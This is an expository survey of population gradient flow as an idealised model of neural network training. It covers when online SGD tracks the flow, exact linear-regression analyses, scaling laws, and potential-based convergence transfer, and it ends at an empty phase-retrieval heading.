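# Population gradient flow as a model of neural network training, and when SGD follows it

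## Population loss, gradient flow and online SGD

Population gradient flow is a differential equation that describes an idealised way of training a neural network. A network computes a function of its input, and that function depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little to reduce the network's errors. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which repeatedly draws some data at random, works out which small change in the parameters would reduce the error on that data, and takes a short step in that direction. In the idealised version, the steps are infinitely short and the data unlimited, so the randomness averages out and the parameters follow a smooth, predictable path. Theorists can sometimes solve for this path exactly, and more often can prove where it ends. They must work out separately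 whether SGD ends in the same place and how many samples it needs to get there.

### Definitions

Write θ for the parameters, z for one sample (say, an input together with its correct output) and ℓ(θ; z) for the error on that sample. The population loss is the expected error over the distribution that generates the data:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)].

In practice, one cannot compute the population loss exactly without access to the whole data distribution. With a training set z₁, …, zₙ, one can instead compute the empirical loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ). The two can differ greatly, because a network with enough parameters can memorise the n samples, bring the empirical loss to zero and still do badly on new ones.

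Gradient descent on the population loss repeats the update θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ), where η is the step size. Online SGD replaces the unknown gradient by the gradient on a single fresh sample:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇ℓ(θₖ; zₖ).

Because zₖ is a fresh sample that was not used to compute θₖ, its gradient equals ∇L(θₖ) on average. Each step of online SGD is therefore a noisy but unbiased gradient step on the population loss. On a second pass through the same data, the parameters already depend on the samples, so the sample gradients are no longer unbiased.

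Population gradient flow is the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Gradient descent is Euler's method for solving the gradient flow equation. Each step computes the gradient and moves as if it stayed constant for a time η, so k steps correspond to flow time t = kη. With η = 0.01, a flow time of 5 takes 500 steps, which for online SGD means 500 samples. With η = 0.001, the same flow time takes 5,000 samples. The number of samples needed for learning therefore depends on the step size as well as the flow time.

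Some papers apply gradient flow to the empirical loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026) proved that for linear convolutional networks, under a mild condition on the training data, this flow always converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Their theorem concerns the fit to a fixed data set, so any claim about new data would need a separate argument. Results about the population loss L don't need that extra argument, because L already measures the error on new data.

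### How fresh the samples are in practice

Pre-training, the first and longest stage in building a large language model, comes fairly close to using each sample once, but some data is repeated. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of passes for every source in the model's training data. The first phase starts from about 16.35 trillion raw tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Repeats bring the pool to about 23.05 trillion, of which the run used about 20 trillion. The better web text and the synthetic text get two to six passes, the medium-quality web text gets none, and one scarce German collection gets 8.4. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, caps web text at seven copies; one of its example schedules drops the worst 40% and shows the best 5% seven times. Repetition tends to fall on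 selected material like this because, as Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, general web text is much easier to scale than code, mathematics or medical writing.

The effect of this departure on the loss depends on the number of passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated and on fresh web text and compared the losses. A token in its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes when the training budget was small relative to the model, and after about ten when it was large. Two passes are therefore almost as good as online training for the final loss, but these losses do not show whether the parameters take similar paths.

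Such runs fit the assumption of fresh data better than the assumption of plain SGD. Droste and colleagues averaged each gradient over about 25 million tokens and used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Averaging over B independent samples reduces the noise by a factor of √B, so it does not by itself weaken the comparison with the flow, but the rescaling changes the differential equation.

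### Why researchers study the flow

SGD can fail because its steps are too long, it has too few samples, the draw is unlucky, or the loss surface traps descent. Population gradient flow has no step size and no random draws, so its success depends only on the loss surface and the starting point. *From Gradient Flow on Population Loss to Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kale, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes convergence of the flow, which is a purely deterministic optimisation problem, from a proof that SGD succeeds with one fresh example per step, which is a learning result and includes a bound on the number of samples. A theorist can therefore determine whether the flow converges before analysing SGD.

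Gradient flow also makes the calculus easier. By the chain rule, dL/dt = −‖∇L(θ)‖² along the flow, so the loss never increases. A step of SGD can increase the loss, so a proof about SGD has to show that these increases do not accumulate.

The third advantage of population gradient flow is that in many models it reduces from thousands or millions of coordinates to a few summary statistics. The simplest family of such models has one hidden direction.

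### Single-index models, overlap and the Hermite expansion

In a single-index model the output depends on the input only through one projection. *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model* (2025) uses the standard form

y = g(θ\*·x) + noise,

where x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, θ\* is an unknown unit vector and g, the link function, maps numbers to numbers. Take d = 10,000 and g(t) = t². There are ten thousand inputs, but a single weighted sum of them, squared, determines the output. A multi-index model has a few such sums in place of one.

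Suppose the learner's estimate is also a unit vector, θ. Its overlap with the hidden direction is m = θ·θ\*, which equals 1 when θ = θ\* and 0 when the two are perpendicular. At a random start, the overlap is about 1/√d in size, or about 0.01 in the example. Weak recovery means that the overlap stays above some positive constant however large d becomes, and strong recovery means that it tends to 1.

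To find the loss as a function of m, one expands g in Hermite polynomials. These are h₀(t) = 1, h₁(t) = t, h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2 and so on. The general formula, which *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) states for any dimension, reads in one dimension

hₖ(t) = (−1)ᵏ μ⁽ᵏ⁾(t) / (√k! · μ(t)),

with μ the Gaussian density and μ⁽ᵏ⁾ its k-th derivative. Under the Gaussian distribution the product of two different Hermite polynomials has mean zero, and the square of each has mean one. They thus work like perpendicular axes, and every function with a finite mean square is a sum Σ αₖhₖ. For the example, t² = 1 + √2·h₂(t), so α₀ = 1, α₂ = √2 and all other coefficients vanish.

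These polynomials suit the problem because of one identity: the mean of hⱼ(θ·x)·hₖ(θ\*·x) is mᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. If the learner knows g and lacks only the direction, half the mean squared error (leaving out the label noise, which adds a constant) becomes

L = Σ αₖ²(1 − mᵏ).

For g(t) = t², the population loss is 2(1 − m²). The loss depends on the 10,000 coordinates only through the single number m, which *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) attributes to the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian distribution.

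The flow shrinks in the same way. Write the loss as φ(m) and keep θ on the unit sphere. The gradient along the sphere is φ′(m)(θ\* − mθ), and taking the inner product with θ\* gives

dm/dt = −φ′(m)(1 − m²).

*Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) relies on this reduction for a class of estimation problems. In the example, the reduced equation is dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²), which one can solve by hand. From m = 0.01, the flow reaches 0.5 at time 1.0 and 0.99 at time 1.6. More than half of the time passes before m reaches 0.5, because m grows slowly while it is small.

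How long that stretch lasts depends on the information exponent, the degree of the first non-constant term of φ at m = 0. In this setting it is the smallest k ≥ 1 with αₖ ≠ 0. Among the examples in *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026), t and ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers by zero) have exponent 1, while |t| and t² have exponent 2. The function t²·exp(−t²) has exponent 4, although it looks like t² near zero. Its degree-two coefficient is proportional to E[t⁴exp(−t²)] − E[t²exp(−t²)], and the two means are equal, so the coefficient is zero. A higher exponent makes early growth much slower, because near m = 0 the overlap grows at a speed proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. At m = 0.01 that factor is 0.01 for k = 2 and one millionth for k = 4.

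### Stochastic approximation

Mathematicians compared noisy algorithms with differential equations long before anyone applied the method to neural networks. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a procedure that uses shrinking steps to find the root of a function observed only with noise. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) traces SGD to that paper and notes that early work in the field studied algorithms that track the solution of dw/dt = −∇F(w). Lennart Ljung turned the comparison into a general method in 1977. Ljung (1986) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the work began in 1970 with a doctoral student's simulations of self-learning classifiers, some of which converged and some of which diverged for no clear reason. The outcome depended on how a certain function changed sign around the expected end point, and Ljung generalised that observation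 in the 1977 paper. His method treats the algorithm as a noisy Euler scheme, whereas the older probabilistic proofs, according to *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020), needed rather restrictive conditions on the noise. For constant step sizes, *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) credits Ljung and then Harold Kushner with the analysis behind the basic theorem that the differential equation captures the entire path of the estimates when the step is small enough. Modern versions, such as the one in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compare the algorithm with an equation that restarts from the current estimate, so that old errors do not carry over.

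### How far SGD strays from the flow

The basic comparison takes only a few lines. Let ξₖ = ∇ℓ(θₖ; zₖ) − ∇L(θₖ) be the gradient noise at step k. Then a step of online SGD is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηξₖ.

If the flow starts at θₖ and runs for time η, it arrives at θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + ½η²∇²L(θₖ)∇L(θₖ), plus smaller terms. One step of SGD therefore matches running the flow for time η, up to a discretisation error of order η² and noise of size η‖ξₖ‖.

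Over a flow time T, SGD takes T/η steps. Suppose the eigenvalues of the Hessian of L (its matrix of second derivatives) have size at most β, the gradient of L has length at most G, and the noise has root-mean-square length at most σ. In the worst case, the discretisation errors all point the same way and add up to ½βGηT. Each noise term has mean zero given the earlier steps, so the noise terms partly cancel. Their variances add up to (T/η)·η²σ² = ηTσ², so the accumulated noise has a typical length of σ√(ηT). For small η, the noise is usually the larger contribution, since √η shrinks more slowly than η.

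Errors can also grow after they occur. If two solutions of the flow are a distance u apart, their gradients differ by at most βu, so the gap widens at a rate of at most βu and over time T by a factor of at most exp(βT). Grönwall's inequality is the formal version of this argument. Together the pieces give a bound on the largest gap between SGD and the flow up to time T, again in root mean square:

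gap ≤ exp(βT) · (½βGηT + 2σ√(ηT)).

The factor 2 comes from bounding the largest gap up to time T, not only the gap at time T. How closely SGD tracks gradient flow thus depends on the step size, the time horizon and the gradient noise, while the curvature determines how fast errors can grow. For a fixed problem and a fixed T, the gap vanishes as η goes to zero, in agreement with the classical theorems. Two effects limit the comparison at a constant η. The noise never dies out, so SGD eventually stalls at a noise floor, and gradient descent can become unstable when η exceeds 2/β, even without noise.

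The bound can be too weak to be a useful guarantee. If β = σ = 1, T = 10 and the noise part must stay below 0.1, then without the exponential factor a step size of 0.00025 is enough, which means 40,000 samples. With the factor, η has to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the run needs about 20 trillion samples. Recent proofs still have this factor. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) uses Grönwall's inequality to turn an error of size ε into a bound of 2ε·exp(CT), for a constant C, and *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) has a factor exp(CT) in its comparison of discrete and continuous dynamics.

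Whether the factor reflects anything real depends on the loss. If L is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), two solutions of the flow never move apart, and one can do without it. Multiclass logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into categories, has a convex loss. For online SGD in that setting, *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss of SGD and the loss of the flow differ, at every step up to time T, by at most

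½βηT + ⅛β³η²T² + √(2ηMT/δ) + βηMT/δ,

where M sets the scale of the gradient noise. Nothing here is exponential in T. A corollary gives a step size at which SGD's loss stays between one half and three halves of the flow's. One of its conditions is that η be at most a constant times δR²/(MT), with R the flow's loss at time T. Following the flow down to a loss ten times smaller can thus require a step a hundred times smaller, even before one allows for the longer time.

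Near a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions and up in others, the exponential growth does occur. In the example with g(t) = t², the overlap obeys dm/dt ≈ 4m as long as m is small. The flow goes to θ\* from m = 0.01 and to −θ\* from m = −0.01, so noise of that size early in training can determine which one SGD reaches. For this target both have the same loss, since t² doesn't depend on the sign of t, so close tracking is too strict a test of success. Kale and colleagues likewise note that gradient descent and the flow can reach the same minimum along paths that are far apart.

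High dimension makes σ large. In a single-index model, the gradient on one sample is a number times the input x, and a Gaussian vector in d dimensions has length about √d. The accumulated noise is then about √(dηT), which is small only if η is well below 1/(dT), so the run needs many more than dT² samples. For this reason, *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) requires a smaller step for SGD than would suffice for the population flow.

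A long plateau is a problem even with such small steps. Only the part of the noise along θ\* affects the overlap, and Ben Arous and colleagues assume that this part stays of order one as d grows. With a step size η = c/d, the noise in the overlap after a flow time T is about √(cT/d). The initial overlap is 1/√d, so the ratio of the noise to the initial overlap is √(cT), whatever the dimension. If the plateau lasts longer than about 1/c, the noise exceeds the initial overlap before the flow has moved noticeably, so the flow's prediction for the escape is unreliable for any single run.

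Ben Arous and colleagues split training into a search phase, in which SGD wanders and the population dynamics approximate it poorly, and a descent phase, in which the approximation is good. When the dimension is fixed, an analyst can treat the search as burn-in and start the proof after it. Ben Arous and colleagues find this step implicit in approaches based on Ljung's method, but they doubt that it is legitimate in high dimension, where random starts concentrate near an uninformative critical point and the length of the search depends on the dimension.

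## Linear regression, where the flow and SGD can both be solved

In linear regression the population loss is convex, so training has no plateau to escape and can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Any gap between SGD and the flow comes from the step size and the gradient noise, and one can calculate it exactly.

### The flow and the exact recursion

Let x be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian inputs and let y = θ\*·x + ε, where the label noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². (In this section σ² always refers to the labels.) The loss on one sample is ½(θ·x − y)². Write u = θ − θ\* for the parameter error. The mean of (u·x)² is ‖u‖², so the population loss is

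L(θ) = ½‖u‖² + ½σ²,

and its gradient is simply u. The flow is du/dt = −u, and the squared error ‖u‖² shrinks as exp(−2t), whatever the dimension and the label noise. It falls to a hundredth of its initial value at t = 2.3.

A step of online SGD takes u to u − ηx(x·u) + ηεx. To find the expected squared length after the step, one squares this and averages term by term. The cross term gives −2η‖u‖². The term η²‖x‖²(x·u)² gives η²(d + 2)‖u‖², because the component of x along u contributes its fourth moment, which is 3, and the other d − 1 components contribute 1 each. The label noise adds η²dσ². With eₖ for the expected squared error after k steps,

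eₖ₊₁ = (1 − 2η + (d + 2)η²)eₖ + η²dσ².

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) extend the case without label noise to batches in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*. They credit the original result to Werfel, Xie and Seung's *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*. With B samples per step, the factor multiplying eₖ becomes (1 − η)² + (d + 1)η²/B. As B grows, this factor approaches (1 − η)², the factor for gradient descent on the population loss.

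### The stability limit and the noise floor

The error shrinks only if the factor is below one, which for single samples means η < 2/(d + 2). Gradient descent on the population loss is stable up to η = 2, the curvature limit 2/β with β = 1. For d = 1000 the two limits are 0.002 and 2, and the difference is due entirely to gradient noise. Averaging over a batch of B samples raises the SGD limit to 2B/(B + d + 1), which reaches half the gradient descent limit when B is about d.

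Below the limit the error settles where eₖ₊₁ = eₖ. This is the noise floor:

e∞ = ηdσ² / (2 − η(d + 2)).

With d = 1000, σ² = 1, a target of unit norm and a start at θ = 0, the initial squared error is 1. At η = 0.001, half the stability limit, the floor is about 1.0. After 5,000 steps the flow predicts a squared error of 0.00005, but SGD still has an expected error of 1.0, no better than a model that always outputs zero. The average of SGD's final parameters over many runs is within 1% of θ\*, because the mean of u shrinks by exactly 1 − η per step, but a single run ends at θ\* plus a random vector of length about one. At η = 0.00001 the floor is about 0.005, and SGD reaches an error of 0.01 after about 266,000 samples, close to the flow's prediction of 230,000.

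For large d the recursion turns into a differential equation of its own. With c = ηd it reads, in flow time,

de/dt = −(2 − c)e + cσ²,

where the flow has de/dt = −2e. The dimension enters only through the product ηd. The flow is a good guide to SGD as long as ηd is well below 2 and the error is still well above ηdσ²/2. Unlike in the general bound on the gap, the accumulated noise levels off, because descent removes old noise as fast as new noise arrives.

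Without label noise, every sample gradient is zero at θ\*, so the floor disappears. The best step size is then 1/(d + 2), and reducing the expected loss a hundredfold takes about 4,600 samples for d = 1000.

### Step-size decay

Since the floor is roughly proportional to η, the remedy is to lower η as training proceeds. The recursion even yields the best schedule. Choosing η to minimise eₖ₊₁ gives

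ηₖ = eₖ / ((d + 2)eₖ + dσ²),

and substituting this back gives eₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηₖ)eₖ. While the error is much larger than σ², the step stays near 1/(d + 2) and the error falls exponentially. Once the error is much smaller than σ², the step shrinks like 1/k and the error like dσ²/k. In the example SGD reaches 0.01 after about 104,000 samples, against 194,000 for the best constant step. One doesn't know eₖ in practice, so one sets a decay in advance.

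Over the same flow time, the flow would multiply the squared error by about 1 − 2ηₖ, so at the most efficient step size, gradient noise cancels half of the descent. A run that follows the flow closely has to use smaller steps than this and therefore needs more samples.

Decaying the step size does make SGD and gradient flow end at the same population loss, and this holds for more general data too. *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (Paquette, Adlam and colleagues, 2022) compares SGD that draws repeatedly from a fixed training set with gradient flow on the same set. If the step size tends to zero while the total flow time goes to infinity, the extra population loss of SGD over the flow tends to zero.

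### Inputs with unequal variances

Real inputs rarely have equal variances in all directions. Suppose the i-th input has variance λᵢ. Along the flow, each coordinate of the error evolves separately as uᵢ(t) = uᵢ(0)·exp(−λᵢt), so the error shrinks faster in high-variance directions. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, the squared error falls to 1% of its initial value at t = 2.3 in the first direction and at t = 230 in the second.

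SGD couples the directions. Let cᵢ be the expected squared error in direction i and let S = Σ λⱼcⱼ, which is twice the excess loss. For Gaussian inputs, one step replaces cᵢ by

(1 − 2ηλᵢ + 2η²λᵢ²)cᵢ + η²λᵢ(S + σ²).

An error in any one direction therefore adds noise to all of them. Solving for the steady state shows that SGD is stable when ηλᵢ < 1 for every i and Σ ηλᵢ/(1 − ηλᵢ) < 2. With equal variances this is again η < 2/(d + 2). With 1,000 inputs of variance 1/i², the limit on η is about 0.61 instead of 0.002, and adding more inputs hardly changes it. For small steps, the total variance V = Σ λᵢ replaces d, and the limiting excess loss is then ½ησ²V/(2 − ηV). *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (2024) gives the same formula with a different scaling of the step.

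Bordelon and Pehlevan found such uneven spectra in practice. When they trained a linear model on 4,000 random features to distinguish handwritten eights from nines, the loss fell as a power of the number of steps. With equal variances, the loss would have decayed exponentially, with a time constant proportional to the number of features.

When gradient flow fits some directions faster than others, step-size decay can also help for a reason unrelated to noise. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, constructed a regression with two equally common directions, noiseless labels and three training samples. With probability 3/4, two samples lie along one direction and one along the other. Gradient flow on the training loss then fits the over-represented direction first, and stopping it at a small training loss ε leaves a population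 loss of about 1.5ε. Gradient descent with large initial steps instead bounces along the over-represented direction while it fits the other one. If it then switches to small steps and stops at the same training loss, the population loss is about 0.75ε. The effect depends on the mismatch between training loss and population loss, so it does not arise when the flow runs on the population loss.

### Exact risk equations in high dimension

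The recursion describes an average over runs. In high dimension a single run follows nearly the same curve. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, showed that a stochastic differential equation (a differential equation with a random forcing term) reproduces the loss of SGD in this limit, and Collins–Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, proved the version for fresh samples. They take a step size γ/d and measure time as τ = k/d. The population loss Ψ of SGD then solves

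Ψ(τ) = L(flow at time γτ) + ∫₀^τ K(τ − s)Ψ(s) ds, with K(τ) = (γ²/d) Σ λᵢ² exp(−2γλᵢτ).

The first term is the loss of the flow. The integral adds up the noise from all earlier times. The strength of the noise at time s is proportional to the loss Ψ(s), and descent then damps that noise at the same rates as the flow damps any other error. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette bound the gap between a single run and this equation by roughly exp(Cn/d)/√d after n samples, for n up to a constant times d·log d. This bound still has the exponential factor from the general bound, but it no longer requires γ to be small.

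Since K is positive, the loss of SGD is never below that of the flow in this limit. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues reach the same conclusion for repeated sampling, and use it to rule out the idea that, in least squares, gradient noise itself leads SGD to solutions that generalise better. In their simulations, single runs in dimension 2,000 match the predicted curves, as do runs on 6,000 random features of synthetic images from the CIFAR-5M data set. Schmid and Murray (2026) note in *Stochastic learning flow* that exact equations of this kind rely on the loss being quadratic, so nonlinear networks need other corrections.

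### Batch size and scaling laws

A larger batch always gives a lower loss after a given number of steps, but it uses more samples. With d = 1000, no label noise and the best step size for each batch size, 1,001 steps of single-sample SGD multiply the error by 0.37, whereas one step on a batch of 1,001 samples multiplies it by 0.5. Bordelon and Pehlevan prove that B = 1 is optimal for a fixed number of samples when the variances are equal. For power-law variances, the best batch size is still one when the step size is small, but is larger when the step size is large. These comparisons count arithmetic, and a larger batch may still finish sooner on parallel hardware.

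The same equations predict scaling laws, the power laws by which loss falls as models and training runs grow. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the i-th input coordinate has standard deviation i^(−α), the target has coefficients i^(−β), and there is no label noise. After r steps, the main part of the flow's loss is of order r^(−(1 + β/α) + 1/(2α)), and SGD noise adds a term of order r^(−2 + 1/(2α)). For α = 1 and β = 2, these are r^(−2.5) and r^(−1.5), so the noise soon dominates. For α = 1 and β = 0.75, the flow's term is r^(−1.25), which falls more slowly than the noise term, so the noise does not affect the law. For α above 1/4, the noise changes the best achievable trade-off between loss and computation when β exceeds both α and 1/2. The flow therefore gives the wrong scaling law for easy targets, those with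 large β, because its own error falls faster than the SGD noise.

Label noise makes the schedule matter as well. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, assume variances k^(−b) and a target whose k-th direction contributes k^(−a) to the loss. At constant η the excess loss after T steps is of order

(ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + σ²η/B.

The first term is the error of the flow at time ηT and the second is the noise floor. For a = 3.5 and b = 2, the best constant step gives a loss of order T^(−5/9), and the best schedule gives T^(−5/7). If a > b, the best schedule decays the step polynomially over the whole run. If a < b, the flow itself is slow, so the best schedule keeps the largest stable step for nearly all of training and lowers it only near the end. Both schedules require knowing T in advance. Bordelon and Mori saw signs of the a < b case in an image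 classifier trained with SGD, and of the a > b case in a language model with 125 million parameters. The language model was trained with Adam, which the theory doesn't cover.

One can instead keep the step large and increase the batch. Using a criterion from 2025 work by Meterez and colleagues, Bordelon and Mori show that for a > b this reaches the same loss from the same number of samples in fewer steps. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) starts from the law of Paquette, Xiao and colleagues to study an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. It also cites 2025 results on how reusing data changes the law for SGD.

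### Heavy-tailed inputs

All the Gaussian formulas depend on a fourth moment, so inputs with heavier tails produce more gradient noise. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a centred Gaussian and 9 for an exponential distribution shifted to mean zero. For a single input with variance one and kurtosis q, a step on B samples multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − η)² + (q − 1)η²/B, and label noise adds to the result. Over the same time the flow multiplies the error by exp(−2η), or about 1 − 2η + 2η². The two factors agree to second order when B = q − 1, which is 2 for Gaussian inputs and 8 for exponential ones. SGD is slower than the flow when B is below this value. It is slightly faster when B is above it, because a finite step moves further than the flow does in the same time.

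*A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ankirchner and Perko, 2024) compares the flow with two stochastic differential equations, one with constant noise and one whose noise depends on the current parameters. The equation with parameter-dependent noise is the most accurate for small batches, the one with constant noise for intermediate batches, and the flow for large batches. Label noise raises the batch size at which the flow becomes the most accurate. With one Gaussian input, σ² = 1 and a start at distance 1 from the target, this batch size is 2.9 at time 0.5 and 8.7 at time 2. With a start at distance 0.1, it is 88 at time 0.5, because SGD then spends most of its time fluctuating around the minimum.

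These thresholds are reliable only for one input dimension (d = 1). Ankirchner and Perko extend their analysis to Gaussian inputs in any dimension, but for independent standard inputs without label noise, their noise formula gives a total variance of 2‖u‖², while the recursion gives (d + 1)‖u‖², which matches only when d = 1. According to the recursion, SGD and the flow agree to second order at batch size d + 1, so for d = 1000 the batch size is 1,001 rather than 2.

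## When convergence of the flow implies convergence of SGD: phase retrieval and matrix square roots

In most nonlinear models the flow is much easier to analyse than SGD, so a theorem that turns its convergence into convergence of SGD would be useful. Kale and colleagues prove one by finding a quantity that decreases along the flow and showing that SGD decreases it too, whatever path SGD takes. This avoids having to show that SGD stays close to the flow's path, where the general bound on the gap grows exponentially with time.

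### Potentials and convergence rates

Let the minimum of L be zero. A potential is a non-negative function Φ of the parameters that satisfies

∇Φ(θ)·∇L(θ) ≥ g(L(θ))

for some increasing function g with g(0) = 0. (This g is unrelated to the link function of a single-index model.) By the chain rule, dΦ/dt = −∇Φ·∇L ≤ −g(L) along the flow, so the potential falls quickly while the loss is high. Since it can't drop below zero, the integral of g(L) over time is at most Φ(θ(0)). The loss never increases along the flow, so g(L) is smallest at the end, and therefore

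g(L(θ(t))) ≤ Φ(θ(0))/t.

For a convex loss with its minimum at θ\*, half the squared distance to θ\* is a potential with g(z) = z, because convexity implies ∇L(θ)·(θ − θ\*) ≥ L(θ). The flow then satisfies L(θ(t)) ≤ ‖θ(0) − θ\*‖²/(2t).

That a potential yields a rate was well known. Kale and colleagues prove the converse, that a rate yields a potential. Suppose the flow from θ has a loss of at most R(θ, t) after time t. Then

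Φ(θ) = ∫₀^∞ g(R(θ, t)) dt

is a potential, provided that the integrals involved converge and that R is consistent along the flow: restarting the clock at a later point of the path must not give a worse bound than the original one. The idea is easiest to see when R is the actual loss and g(z) = z. Φ(θ) is then the total loss that the flow from θ has yet to accumulate. After a short time dt the flow has used up L(θ)dt of this total, so Φ falls at a rate of exactly L.

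For an exponential rate, R(θ, t) = L(θ)·exp(−λt), the integral is L(θ)/λ. The condition on the potential then becomes

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ λL(θ),

which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, after two mathematicians who studied it in 1963. Conversely, the inequality gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −λL, and hence the exponential rate. The flow thus converges at rate λ from every starting point if and only if the inequality holds everywhere. Linear regression without label noise satisfies it with λ = 2, in agreement with the decay exp(−2t) of the squared error. If the right-hand side is a higher power of L, the flow converges polynomially instead.

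The inequality doesn't require convexity, but it rules out every critical point with positive loss, including saddles. A loss with saddles needs a different potential, which depends on where the flow starts.

### From the flow to SGD

By Taylor's theorem, a step of online SGD changes the potential by

Φ(θₖ₊₁) − Φ(θₖ) = −η∇Φ(θₖ)·∇ℓ(θₖ; zₖ) + ½η²·∇ℓᵀ∇²Φ(θ̃)∇ℓ,

where θ̃ lies between the two points. Because the sample is fresh, the first term on the right has mean −η∇Φ·∇L, which is at most −ηg(L(θₖ)). If the quadratic form in the second term has mean at most C, summing over T steps gives

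average of E[g(L(θₖ))] ≤ Φ(θ₀)/(ηT) + ½ηC.

The best step size is √(2Φ(θ₀)/(CT)), and with it the bound is √(2CΦ(θ₀)/T).

A single constant C rarely works over the whole parameter space, since the gradients of most nonlinear models grow without limit. Kale and colleagues therefore use three increasing functions ψ, ρ and χ, and require at every point that

- the gradient satisfies ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ ψ(L(θ)),
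- the curvature of the potential satisfies ‖∇²Φ(θ)‖ ≤ ρ(Φ(θ)), and
- the gradient noise ξ satisfies Pr(‖ξ‖² ≥ s·χ(L(θ))) ≤ exp(−s) for all s.

Under these conditions everything stays bounded as long as Φ does, and the harder part of the proof is showing that Φ does. Kale and colleagues follow a rescaled potential, corrected so that it never increases on average, and stop it as soon as it passes a set level. A concentration inequality then shows that, if η is of order 1/√T up to logarithms, the rescaled potential with high probability doesn't pass that level within T steps. It follows that, with probability at least 0.7, a randomly chosen iterate of SGD has g(L) of order 1/√T, again up to logarithms.

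The theorem holds even if SGD doesn't follow the flow. With η = c/√T, a run of T steps covers a flow time of c√T, and the accumulated noise σ√(ηT·η) equals cσ regardless of T. Longer runs therefore reach a lower loss without getting closer to the flow's path.

The rate of 1/√T is often pessimistic. Shrinking the steps gives a faster rate when the curvature of L is at most H and the noise variance is at most σ², although Kale and colleagues call 1/√T optimal under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Taking Φ = L in the Taylor expansion shows that for η ≤ 1/H the expected loss after a step is at most (1 − λη/2)L + ½Hη²σ². If η is proportional to 1/k at step k, with a large enough constant of proportionality, the expected loss is of order 1/k, as in linear regression.

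SGD can even converge exponentially at a fixed step size if the noise vanishes along with the loss. In *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, An and Lu (2023) assume the inequality only in a ball of radius r around the starting point, with λr² > 4L(θ₀), a condition they take from Chatterjee. They also assume that the loss stays away from zero near the edge of the ball and that the noise variance is at most proportional to the loss. If the initial loss is small enough, SGD stays in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ, and when it does, its loss falls exponentially. Their proof bounds the total distance SGD travels, which is finite because each step shrinks with the loss. This argument fails if the noise is merely bounded, and An and Lu describe cases in which SGD with shrinking steps then fails to converge inside the ball.

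### A convex loss on which gradient descent is slow

Convergence of the flow is not enough without some regularity condition, even for convex losses and without noise. Kale and colleagues show this with a loss that depends on n coordinates u₁, …, uₙ and one more coordinate v:

L(u, v) = ½(Σ|uᵢ|^(3/2))^(4/3) + q(v), with q(v) = v² for |v| ≤ ½ and |v| − ¼ otherwise.

The loss is convex, so the flow converges at rate 1/t with a constant that depends only on the initial distance. If v starts at 1 and every uᵢ starts at n^(−2/3), the initial distance is close to 1 for large n. Each step of gradient descent multiplies every uᵢ by 1 − ηn^(1/3). If η is at least 2/n^(1/3), the uᵢ never shrink, and their part of the loss stays at ½ or more. If η is smaller, v moves in steps of length η and needs more than n^(1/3)/4 of them to get from 1 to ½.

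With n = 64 million, n^(1/3) is 400, and gradient descent with any constant step size needs more than 100 steps to bring the loss below 0.1. The flow reaches that loss at time 0.73. Increasing n can make the required number of steps as large as we like, so the flow's rate alone cannot bound it. The example depends on a constant step size, because a single step of size 1/400 sets u to exactly zero, and much larger steps are safe after that.

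The first of the three conditions fails here. The squared gradient can be as large as 2n^(1/3) times the part of the loss that comes from u, so no single function ψ works for all n. The flow descends such steep directions almost at once, but gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the steepest direction, which makes it move slowly in the others.

### Phase retrieval

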